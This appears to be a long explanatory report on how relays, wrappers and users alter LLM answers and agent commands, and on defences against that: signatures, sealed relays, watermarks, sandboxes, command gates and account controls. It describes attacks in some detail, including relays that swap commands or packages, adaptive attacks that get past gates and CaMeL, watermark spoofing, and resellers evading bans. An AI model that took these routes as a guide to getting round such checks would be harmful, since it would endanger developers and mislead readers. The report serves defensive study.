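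This design keeps a signed record that the user can check later, whereas AEGIS's guarantee applies only to the live connection. But the enclave must also build the request to the provider and repackage the answer. The signature therefore shows that the user received what the enclave's program sent, and the user must trust that program to have handled the provider's text correctly. The record can also leak information, because someone who knows that a user asked one of two questions could hash both and see which one matches the hash in the record.

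In controlled tests, the software added 0.442 milliseconds of delay at the 95th percentile. That figure isn't comparable with AEGIS's 5.7 milliseconds because the set-ups differed. The enclave prototype completed 30 live requests, but each could use only one provider, so nobody has yet tested the switching rules on live providers.

| Design | Who must adopt it, besides the user | Protects prose | Lets a relay change the format | Main test |
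|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c | The provider | No | Yes, if the standard form of the commands survives | Five models, with the researchers signing |
| AEX | The provider, and any relay that edits answers | Yes | Yes, with a signed receipt | A local simulator |
| AEGIS | The relay's operator | Yes | No | 300 requests to three services |
| Wang and Tian | The relay's operator | Yes | Yes, inside the enclave | 30 live requests |

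### What providers already sign

Some providers already sign parts of their models' output, but they do this so that they can check it themselves, not so that readers can. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic signs the blocks of reasoning that Claude writes before an answer. When a developer's software sends a block back in the next turn, Anthropic's servers check that Claude wrote it. Google does the same for Gemini 3 and also signs tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing from the next request.

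These signatures protect the provider from a customer who might alter the model's earlier reasoning, but they don't let the customer check what arrived. Even if Google's servers detected a changed tool call, they would do so on the next turn, after the agent had run the command. The relay also carries that next request, so it could restore the original call before Google's servers check it.

OpenAI offers a setting that forces tool calls to follow a specified structure. A relay can also write a correctly structured call, so the structure doesn't show where a call came from. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps logs of requests but doesn't sign individual calls.

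*Beyond Training* reviewed four companies' documentation as it stood on 22 May 2026 and found none that issued a certificate for each complete answer. In April, Liu and colleagues had also found that no provider enforced a cryptographic check between the model and the user's software. A company could have introduced such a measure after 22 May.

The main obstacle is probably coordination rather than technology. Anthropic and Google already create signatures at large scale, and *Beyond Training* estimates that other companies could adopt the existing kind within 6 to 12 months if a regulator required it. Signatures that outsiders can check would need further specification. Providers would have to agree on what to sign and publish their keys, and agent developers would have to add the check.

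### What a valid signature proves

Suppose a provider signs every complete answer but runs its output filter *f* before the signing program. The signature then covers the filtered answer *f*(*y*), not the model's original answer *y*. A stock message that replaces an answer about Tiananmen Square would carry a valid signature. The signature verifies only what the provider sent, so a reader still has to trust the provider about what the model wrote.

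The provider could also have used a cheaper model than it advertised, or given the model instructions that the reader can't see. Guan says AEX can't rule out either possibility, or that the answer is false. If a model invents a court case, the signature proves only that the invented case is genuine model output.

A wrapper could change what the reader is told without editing the answer, by instructing the model to present the official line. The signature on that answer would be valid for the wrapper's request but not for the question the reader typed. The reader would discover the difference only if their software compared the wrapper's request with their question, which is why both sign-c and AEX include the request in what they sign.

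#### After the check

A signature also can't protect text on a device that someone else controls. It would not have stopped the browser extension that Ryu and colleagues tested, which changed the code only as participants copied it. An agent should check the signature as late as possible before running a command. Malicious software with full control of the computer could still disable the check or change the command afterwards.

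#### Who would check?

The developer in case A has good reason to verify commands and can install the necessary software once. But the readers in case B may not know that the site relies on another company's model, in which case they won't expect that company's signature or have its key. The wrapper can leave out the signature without changing how its pages look. To detect this, readers would need a separate program with a record of which provider the site uses, and a state that had blocked the original chatbot could block that program too.

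If the wrapper changed four words in a long answer, a failed check would also show only that the text wasn't the provider's, not which words had changed or whether they mattered. Correcting a spelling mistake would produce the same warning as changing who the answer blames for a war.

In case C, where a user edits an answer for their own use, a signature matters only if the user publishes the edited version as the model's own words. Readers could then ask for a matching signature, which the user could not produce. But an honest person who quotes two sentences from a long signed answer could not produce one either, because the signature covers the whole text. People also copy answers into emails, essays and social media posts without the signature, so its absence there is hardly evidence of tampering.

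## Can a watermark reveal that a text was edited?

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider creates in an answer's word choices and that a detector can later recognise. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, it stays with the answer when people copy it, unlike a signature. An ordinary watermark also survives small edits, which helps to trace a text to its source but means the watermark rarely shows whether anyone has changed the text.

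### How the detector counts

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard design. Before the model picks a token, a program hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random, typically into two halves. It then adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every token in one half, called the favoured half. Anyone who knows the rule can later rebuild the split at each position without running the model.

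With δ = 2, one of the tested settings, the odds of a favoured token rise by a factor of about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is favoured, the model then picks the favoured one 88% of the time. The increase has little effect when only one word fits. If "Obama" has a 99.9% chance of following "Barack" and isn't favoured, its chance is still at least 99.2%. Text that leaves the model few choices of word therefore carries a weak watermark.

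Let *T* be the number of tokens, *g* the number of favoured ones, and *c* the share that would be favoured by chance. The detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − *cT*) / √(*Tc*(1 − *c*)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which *g* exceeds the chance level. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, 150 of them favoured, and *c* is 0.5. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so *z* is 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. Their own 200-token texts contained 159.5 favoured tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

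Suppose someone replaces 10 of the 200 tokens. Each replacement can affect two scored positions, its own and the next one, because each token determines the next split. At worst, the text loses 20 favoured tokens, which leaves 130 and a *z* of 4.2, still above the threshold. Only an editor who knew the splits could remove that many. Random replacements would leave about 145 favoured tokens and a *z* of 6.4. Bringing *z* below 4 would take about 44 random replacements, more than a fifth of the text.

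Changing ten words is more than enough to reverse a text's meaning. The Ukraine edit replaces "initiated" with "was provoked into" and "military" with "special". If each word is one token, the edit affects six scored positions in the new sentence, and *z* for the 200-token answer stays at 6.3 or higher.

### Credit for words the model never wrote

A watermark can survive an edit that changes a sentence's meaning, so anyone who relied on the detector would attribute the altered sentence to the model. Exploiting a watermark this way is usually called *piggyback spoofing*. In experiments for *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024), researchers had GPT-4 change a few words in watermarked sentences to make them inaccurate. The edited sentences were fluent but false, and the detector still recognised the watermark.

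*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example of a larger change, in which an editor turned a model's praise into harsh criticism. The share of favoured words fell only from 0.95 to 0.85. When the editor changed only the second half of the text, the share was 0.92.

The detector can't find the edit by looking for unfavoured tokens either, because a quarter of the tokens in the 200-token example were unfavoured before any edit. About three of the six positions the Ukraine edit affects would be favoured by chance. But six neighbouring tokens in the unedited answer would include three or fewer favoured ones about 17% of the time, so the altered phrase wouldn't stand out.

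In case B, where a wrapper re-slants political answers, the original watermark could therefore make propaganda look like the foreign model's own account. It might also help a fact-checker discover which company's model the site uses, but the fact-checker would need other evidence to show that the wrapper had edited the answer.

### Why one watermark can't do both jobs

An edit damages more of the watermark when more of the earlier text determines each split of the vocabulary. If only the previous token matters, changing one token spoils two positions, its own and the next. If the previous 50 tokens matter, it can spoil 51. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most designs use one to three tokens because their designers want the watermark to survive editing.

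A longer window would make the watermark fragile, but a low score still wouldn't prove that someone edited the text, because text that never had a watermark also scores low.

Some researchers have tried to tie the watermark to meaning, so that a paraphrase preserves it and a reversal of meaning destroys it. One approach derives the splits from a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a passage is about. According to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025), standard embedding models often miss a large change of meaning if only a few words differ. The spoofing defence from 2025 trains its embedding model to respond to changes of meaning but not to harmless rewording. Somebody still has to decide which training examples change the meaning, as with a filter's labels.

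### A durable watermark and a fragile one

*Bileve* (2024) combines a durable statistical pattern with a digital signature hidden in the word choices. The program signs the opening tokens, then steers the choice of later tokens to encode the signature. If someone changes the signed opening, verification should fail, but the statistical pattern should still indicate that the model produced the text.

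Feng and colleagues ran Bileve's published code and found that 91.1% of unmodified texts failed verification. The signature covers token numbers, and software checking the finished text may divide it into tokens differently than the model did. When the researchers supplied the original token numbers, every text passed. The signature also protected only the first 44 tokens, and the next 512 carried the signature but were not protected by it. The writing was also worse, with a perplexity of 62.2, about six times that of the researchers' own design. Perplexity is higher when another language model finds a text less predictable.

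That design, called Cocktail, puts two statistical watermarks into every token. It borrows its method from SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method adjusts the token probabilities in several rounds, each with a new random split into favoured and other tokens. If the favoured tokens hold a share *q* of the probability, a round multiplies the probability of each favoured token by 2 − *q* and that of every other token by 1 − *q*. When *q* is 0.6, the factors are 1.4 and 0.4. Over many random splits these changes average out, so the model chooses each token as often as it would without a watermark.

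Cocktail divides 30 rounds between its durable and fragile watermarks. The durable watermark's splits depend on the previous token, while the fragile watermark's splits depend on all the text so far, so changing one word disrupts the fragile watermark from there to the end. The detector reports an intact text if both scores are high, tampering if only the durable score is high, and no watermark if the durable score is low.

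The table gives results for news-style text from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with thresholds set to allow a 1% false alarm rate. The Cocktail version shown uses four durable rounds for each fragile one.

| Watermark | Traced to the model, unedited | Traced after paraphrasing | Flagged as edited, sentiment reversed | Flagged as edited, random tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 100.0% | 86.0% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
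| SynthID-Text | 100.0% | 91.2% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| SIR, based on sentence embeddings | 99.0% | 87.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cocktail | 99.8% | 92.4% | 97.2% | 89.5% |

Across two models and two sets of prompts, Cocktail flagged between 89.5% and 100% of edited texts, while no single watermark flagged more than 23.1%. For the single watermarks, the researchers counted a text as flagged if it scored lower than 99% of unedited watermarked texts, which made the test fair. Cocktail ignores differences that readers can't see, such as extra spaces and look-alike letters, so a relay that only changes the spacing wouldn't trigger a warning.

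Cocktail's developers obtained these results with models of one billion and four billion parameters. The random replacements changed 5% or 10% of tokens, a larger share than the Ukraine edit would change in a long answer. Even a small edit can be detectable if it comes early, because the fragile watermark fails from that point on. If the first change comes after a fraction *u* of the text, roughly that fraction of the fragile score remains. One intact example scored 9.63, so a change halfway through would lower its score to about 4.8, while one nine-tenths of the way through would lower it only to about 8.7. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that edits confined to the final tokens affect only the tail of the fragile watermark.

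As with a signature, a harmless correction to text with a fragile watermark can trigger the same warning as an edit that adds a political slant. Quoting only the second half of an answer would probably trigger it too, because the watermark depends on earlier text that the detector wouldn't have.

#### "Unforgeable" watermarks

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) explains that an ordinary signature inside a watermark does not tolerate small changes to the text. Cryptographers have therefore also looked for signatures that do.

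*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) presents a mathematical construction that accepts texts close to one the model produced and rejects texts far from everything it produced. It measures closeness by the number of substituted symbols, so a change of four words can reverse the meaning and still pass. Another property, called recoverability, would be more useful against such edits. Whenever the detector finds a watermark, it also identifies the source text, so a reader could compare the two versions to see what had changed. The guarantee covers only substitutions, so it might not apply to the Ukraine edit, which also adds words and thereby shifts everything after them.

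### What companies use

Google has built SynthID into its Gemini service and open-sourced the text version, according to InfoQ (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, although six older ones may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes certain sampling settings. The watermark applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Anthropic's cloud partners.

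Anthropic expects some of the watermark to survive light editing, and describes a detected watermark as a sign that Claude was probably involved at some point. The watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude is fully watermarked, even though the ideas are someone else's. Code generally carries less of a watermark than prose, because a program often needs an exact word. The watermark is therefore nearly useless in case A, where a relay changes a short command.

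OpenAI announced its own system, textGrain, in October 2026. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as combining two earlier designs and limiting how much of the model's freedom in choosing words the watermark may use. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that the watermark will be on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the European Union. Developers who connect to OpenAI's models directly can opt in for selected models.

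OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that, with false alarms set at 1%, the company's detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% cut it to 17%. After the milder edit, the detector would still attribute about two-thirds of the texts to OpenAI and would find no watermark in the rest. Neither result would show a reader that someone had edited the text.

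Ordinary readers can't run OpenAI's or Anthropic's detector. OpenAI limits access to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic gives access to groups such as regulators, journalists and fact-checkers, and to some business customers.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a watermark is there. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried ten versions of a published test on a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked, and none detected anything. A redesigned test found a pattern in that model but not in two other Claude models. Desyatirikov judged this result inconclusive because the first model had refused 44% of the requests, and some kinds more than others. After Anthropic added watermarks to the other two models, one of them showed a similar pattern, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

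### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that they were artificially generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Providers of systems already on the market before then have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), under a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus that entered into force on 27 July. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

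The law requires methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but sets no minimum detection rate. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, exempts text shorter than 200 tokens. Many chatbot answers to a single political question are probably that short.

A study published by the European Commission (2026) defines robustness partly as resilience to editing. Its definition of reliability includes how hard a watermark is to learn and forge. None of its five criteria covers whether a watermark can reveal later edits, and the emphasis on resilience favours watermarks that can't. A provider could therefore meet the criteria with a watermark that remains after someone has edited an answer to reverse its meaning.

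People who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about certain matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose that it is AI-generated. Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, notes an exemption for text that has gone through genuine, documented human review or editorial control by someone legally responsible for the publication. A newspaper editor who rewrote a chatbot's account of the war and took responsibility for it would not have to tell readers that a model wrote the first draft, even if the watermark remained.

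## What do layered defences stop, and what do they leave open?

Security engineers usually combine several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies this approach to agents. For each well-known type of attack, it lists the smallest set of defences needed to close the main route, and the risks that would remain even with all of them in place. It also finds that defences cluster around the attacks researchers have studied most.

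Extra layers help against an edited answer only if they act after the edit. If training, a provider's filter and a check on the user's device each missed 5% of the harmful text that reached them, and their misses were independent, only 0.0125% would get past all three. But 5% of the harmful text that a relay had altered would get through, because only the check on the device receives the altered text.

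The table takes the three cases through seven layers.

| Layer | A: a relay alters an agent's command | B: a wrapper re-slants answers | C: a user edits an answer for their own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Acts too early | Acts too early | Limits what the user has to work with |
| Provider's filter | Acts too early | Acts too early | Can withhold the original answer |
| Sealed relay | Prevents the edit, if the operator adopts it | The operator won't adopt it | No relay makes the edit |
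| Origin check | Catches the edit, if the provider signs | Works only for readers who check | Matters only if the user publishes |
| Limits on the agent | Reduce the damage | Nothing runs | Nothing runs |
| Account controls | Can cut off a relay, but not for an edit the provider can't see | The provider's main tool | Can stop further requests |
| Detection after the event | Shows which sessions were exposed | Can reveal a slant | Possible only if the user publishes |

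### Case A: an altered command

A signature such as sign-c or a sealed relay such as AEGIS would protect the command, but the signature needs the provider's help and the sealed relay needs the relay operator's. Until one of them acts, developers who use a relay have to rely on defences that run on their own computers.

#### A gate, a screen and a log

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can install alone. They ran the tests on commands from their own scripts, not from real relays, and Crosley reports the results.

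| Defence | Altered commands | Swapped software packages | Tampering only under set conditions | Harmless commands flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that blocks by default | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Records only | Records only | Records only | None |

The gate stops any command that downloads from a web domain that isn't on the developer's list or installs a package that isn't on a second list. It wrongly stopped 10 of 1,000 harmless commands, and all 10 were downloads from unlisted mirror sites. Liu and colleagues consider it the strongest defence that developers can use immediately. But in a further test, attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time. The gate checks where a file comes from, not what it does, so it can't stop a malicious file on an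 approved site.

The gate also covers only some kinds of tampering. Luo and colleagues tested defences against a relay that changed the code the agent was writing. The defences that caught nothing included a different policy check. The gate would probably have let the edit through too, because such an edit doesn't download or install anything.

Even a well-designed gate may, by default, let commands through when it fails. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can build a gate as a hook, a small program that runs before each command. Crosley warns that if the hook crashes or takes too long, the command goes through the usual permission process, and in a session without human approval it runs. A mistyped file path can disable the gate without warning.

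Anomaly screening scores each command on features such as risky patterns and unusually random-looking text. False alarms are a serious problem, since it would flag 67 of every 1,000 harmless commands for a second look. When Liu and colleagues limited false alarms to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of the plainly altered commands but almost none of the swapped packages. They recommend using it to decide what to review first.

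The log stores each request and the response as it arrived, along with the relay's address and a hash of the response. A million entries would take up about 1.26 gigabytes. The log has no copy of what the provider sent, so it can't reveal an edit by itself. But if a developer later learns that a relay was malicious, the log shows which sessions passed through that relay and which passwords they contained.

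Bills are a weaker clue to tampering. Luo and colleagues note that when a relay has the model polish a tampered answer, that turn uses roughly twice as many tokens. But Wu and colleagues found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, and couldn't tell whether the relays had added text or changed the count. An unexpectedly large bill could therefore have causes other than a tampered answer.

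#### Limiting what the agent may do

Suppose a relay tampers with a fraction *t* of sessions, the developer's checks catch a share *d* of the tampered commands, and each one they miss costs *L* on average. The average loss per session, with at most one tampered command in each, is

*t*(1 − *d*)*L*.

Gates and screening raise *d*, but an attacker who learns how they work may be able to bring it back to zero. Permissions lower *L* by limiting what any command can do, whoever wrote it, so they still help when nobody notices the tampering.

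For example, a developer could let an agent change files in one project folder, give it no saved passwords and block all its network connections except the one to the model. An altered command to delete the developer's photographs would then fail. One to destroy the project would still succeed, but a backup elsewhere would keep the loss small. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study by Liu and colleagues, notes that Claude Code and Codex both support sandboxes like this.

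Safeguards such as a sandbox or a request for approval make a large difference. Liu and colleagues sent altered commands through four agents, including Claude Code and Codex. According to Crosley, the altered commands arrived in a valid form in 100% of cases, and those with swapped packages in 99.6%. These figures measure only how often the commands arrived, and either safeguard could still have stopped them from doing harm.

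Approval is less reliable than a sandbox because it depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. That person sees only the altered version, and a package name with two letters reversed is easy to miss.

A sandbox can't close two gaps. The first is leaked passwords. The agent has to stay connected to the relay, so any password in a file it reads may be sent to the relay in the conversation. Blocking other connections doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to keep passwords where the agent can't read them. The second is flawed code, such as a security fix that the relay has broken. The agent needs permission to edit the file to do its job, and the harm comes later, when somebody deploys the program. Only a security test or a careful code review could catch the flaw.

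Developers can also restrict which tools an agent uses. Wu and colleagues found relays that returned tool calls despite an instruction disabling them, and recommend enforcing such restrictions in the user's own software. Software that blocks disabled tools doesn't depend on the relay to pass the instruction on.

Stricter designs can make an agent much less useful. Luo and colleagues tested CaMeL, which separates an agent's privileges to protect it from malicious instructions in the material it reads. Without a defence or an attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 87.2% of its tasks on AgentDojo. With CaMeL, it completed 37.9%, and none of the travel tasks. CaMeL cut the relay's success rate from 74.6% to 14.5%, but the rate rose to 50.1% when the researchers adapted the relay's attack to target the program that CaMeL runs. CaMeL assumes that this program came from the model, and a dishonest relay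 violates that assumption.

#### Removing the relay

If the agent connects straight to the provider, its TLS connection ends there and no relay can change the command. This is the simplest remedy for case A, and often requires changing only one address in the agent's settings. It doesn't protect against malicious software on the developer's own computer.

According to Luo and colleagues, developers who replace a relay with a direct connection mainly lose the ability to use several providers through one connection. People in countries that a provider doesn't serve may be unable to connect directly. For developers who need a relay, *The Cost of Proxies* recommends a service with an identifiable company behind it over an anonymous seller. An identifiable company is easier to hold responsible, but it could still tamper with answers.

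A company that runs its own relay no longer has to trust a stranger's, but that relay then holds all of the company's keys. Crosley describes eleven security advisories for the relay LiteLLM that entered a public database in October 2026. One flaw let any logged-in user make the relay send its provider keys to a destination of their choice. LiteLLM's developers had released a fix in August, but it protects only the companies that installed it.

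### Case B: a slanted chatbot

Signatures and sealed relays offer little protection here, because the wrapper's operator has no reason to use them and its readers may not know they exist. The remaining tools belong to the provider, which can check its customers, refuse to serve some countries, look for resale and close accounts.

#### How providers have used these tools

Anthropic has described using layered defences against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China, citing national security, and that Chinese laboratories get around this through services that resell access. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of carrying out more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per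 account, so closing any one account would have achieved little.

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes countermeasures that include classifiers, "fingerprints" of suspicious behaviour, stricter checks on new accounts and sharing information with other laboratories. They had some success, as Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. But when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so it still had working accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a new account replaces each banned one, and that a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

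A wrapper would probably be harder to recognise than a distillation campaign, because it forwards ordinary questions from its users and its traffic looks like that of any legitimate app. Distillers send huge numbers of prompts aimed at particular abilities, such as coding.

Okta, which makes login software, found a smaller reseller. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that the service pooled cloud accounts that came with free introductory credit and charged 5–15% of the official price. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. With pooled accounts, the provider sees the reseller's accounts, not its individual customers. Other companies can also intervene, but not always thoroughly. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, added a warning to the reseller's main site but apparently took no action against the address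 that carried customers' requests.

The wider market seems to have survived these measures. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other products. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, relaying a South Korean report, describes resellers that set up shell companies abroad to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon, a method that a state unable to train its own chatbot could also afford.

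Providers also earn money from this traffic. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) puts Anthropic's income from unofficial buyers at up to $2.3 billion. The company's published rules have become stricter, but if this figure is even roughly right, strict enforcement would be expensive.

#### A rule against misrepresentation

A change to Anthropic's usage policy, due to take effect on 12 November 2026, is closer to case B than the campaign against distillation is. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), the policy forbids reselling subscriptions through third-party proxies. It also forbids customers who build Claude into another service from misrepresenting the product or its users. Anthropic can respond with a warning, slower access, suspension or closure.

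The wording matters because it is hard to prove that a wrapper edited an answer. A rule against misrepresentation may require proof only that the site hides or misdescribes what its visitors are using. Such a rule would pose less risk to an openly labelled children's version of a chatbot than to a site that presents political edits as the model's own words.

To enforce it, a provider could have an employee pose as a reader, type an unusual question into the suspected site and search the provider's records for that question. A match would identify the wrapper's account and let the employee compare the stored answer with the one on the screen. An outside auditor usually doesn't have both versions. This would fail if the wrapper reworded questions, sent political ones to another model or admitted only local visitors. The provider would also need to have kept the records and have the right to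 search them.

#### When restrictions help the wrapper

Refusing to serve a country can work against its readers. The state in case B already blocks the foreign chatbot, and a provider that refuses customers from the same country also cuts off direct access to the unaltered answers. Readers then have a stronger reason to use the wrapper and no easy way to compare its answers with the originals.

IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* reports a similar argument about China, where some researchers and developers think tighter access controls have fuelled the trade they were meant to stop. People there generally can't pay Anthropic with a local bank card, while resellers accept WeChat Pay and Alipay. The restrictions may still do more good than harm, because they may make large-scale copying slower and more expensive. But restrictions designed to keep a model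 away from foreign laboratories may not protect foreign readers from a slanted copy of it.

### Why borrow a closed model at all?

An adversary can also download an open model, train it on the official line and run it on rented computers. It then needs no value editor, and no model provider can close its account. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so the adversary would lose little quality. This is a serious objection to treating value editing as a major threat.

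Whether borrowing still pays depends on several costs. Let *c* be the price of an answer from the closed model, *e* the cost of editing it, and *k* the cost of replacing closed accounts, spread over all the answers. Let *o* be the cost of an answer from the adversary's own open model, including its training, and *v* the extra value of the closed model's better answer. Borrowing pays when

*v* > *c* + *e* + *k* − *o*.

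For political questions, *v* is probably close to zero. A model doesn't have to be the best available to repeat a government's account of a war, and a four-month delay hardly matters. For programming or advanced mathematics, *v* may be large enough to justify borrowing. A small or temporary site might also borrow because few people share the cost of the computers, which makes *o* high. Resellers lower *c*, to 5–15% of the official price in the case Okta found.

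The grey market offers some evidence that *v* can be substantial. Chinese customers can use capable domestic models legally, yet DT Next reports that scholars and engineers seek out Claude because they prefer it for writing code. But a preference based on code quality is weak evidence that a propagandist would make the same choice.

Closing accounts raises *k* in the inequality, which may persuade an adversary to stop borrowing the provider's model. The adversary can then switch to an open model and continue to publish slanted answers. The provider would have kept its own model out of the scheme, but what readers see might not change.

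Open models make less difference in case A. The relay's operator wants control of a developer's computer, and gets the opportunity because the developer has asked for a particular model. A good open model doesn't give the operator that access, so developers need the same protection however capable open models become.

### Case C: text in the user's hands

No technical layer controls what a person does with text they already have. An app could disable copying, but anyone who can read an answer can retype it. They can edit it in a word processor, on paper or with a second model that has no connection to the provider.

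The provider can control only what it delivers, and a user can easily delete a warning while keeping the dangerous detail beside it. The provider therefore has a reason to judge some answers by their most dangerous sentence and give less weight to the warnings around it.

Account controls can help before the edit. A provider might notice one customer collecting pieces of information that are harmless alone but forbidden in combination, and stop answering, even if the requests are spread over many conversations. Pooled access weakens this monitoring because, when hundreds of people send requests through a shared set of accounts, one person's requests are scattered among other people's unrelated questions.

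Preventing editing in general would also be undesirable. People shorten and translate answers, correct mistakes, and remove opinions they don't share. A system strict enough to stop the rare harmful edit on a user's own computer would have to inspect all of these edits. It would also have to track the text through every program the user owns, and an open model running on that computer would make the effort pointless.

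### What honest users pay

Each added layer can bring more false alarms. Suppose a developer runs both the gate and the anomaly screening and stops whenever either raises an alarm. If their false alarms were independent, they would interrupt 7.6% of harmless commands, compared with 1.0% for the gate alone. The screening might catch some commands that get past the gate, but the published tests don't show how many. It caught nothing extra among the altered commands and swapped packages in the table, because the gate had already blocked them all.

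At a false-stop rate of 1.0%, an agent that runs 100 harmless commands has a 63% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once, assuming independence. Someone who tires of the interruptions may turn the gate off. The developer can reduce false stops by adding trusted mirror sites to the list, but must then maintain the list.

Checking where an answer came from is comparatively easy for an individual user. Signing and sealing added only milliseconds in the published tests, and neither requires a judgement about each command. Providers, relay operators and the makers of agents have to do most of the work, which may help explain why no major provider yet offers this layer, even though it is the easiest one for users.

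Identity checks can burden one group to protect another. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has expanded identity verification and added biometric checks for some users. Honest customers have to hand over personal information, and people without the right documents may lose access. In case A, the developer who puts up with a gate is also the person it protects, but in case B, identity checks would burden the provider's customers to protect the wrapper's readers, who may never have heard of the provider.
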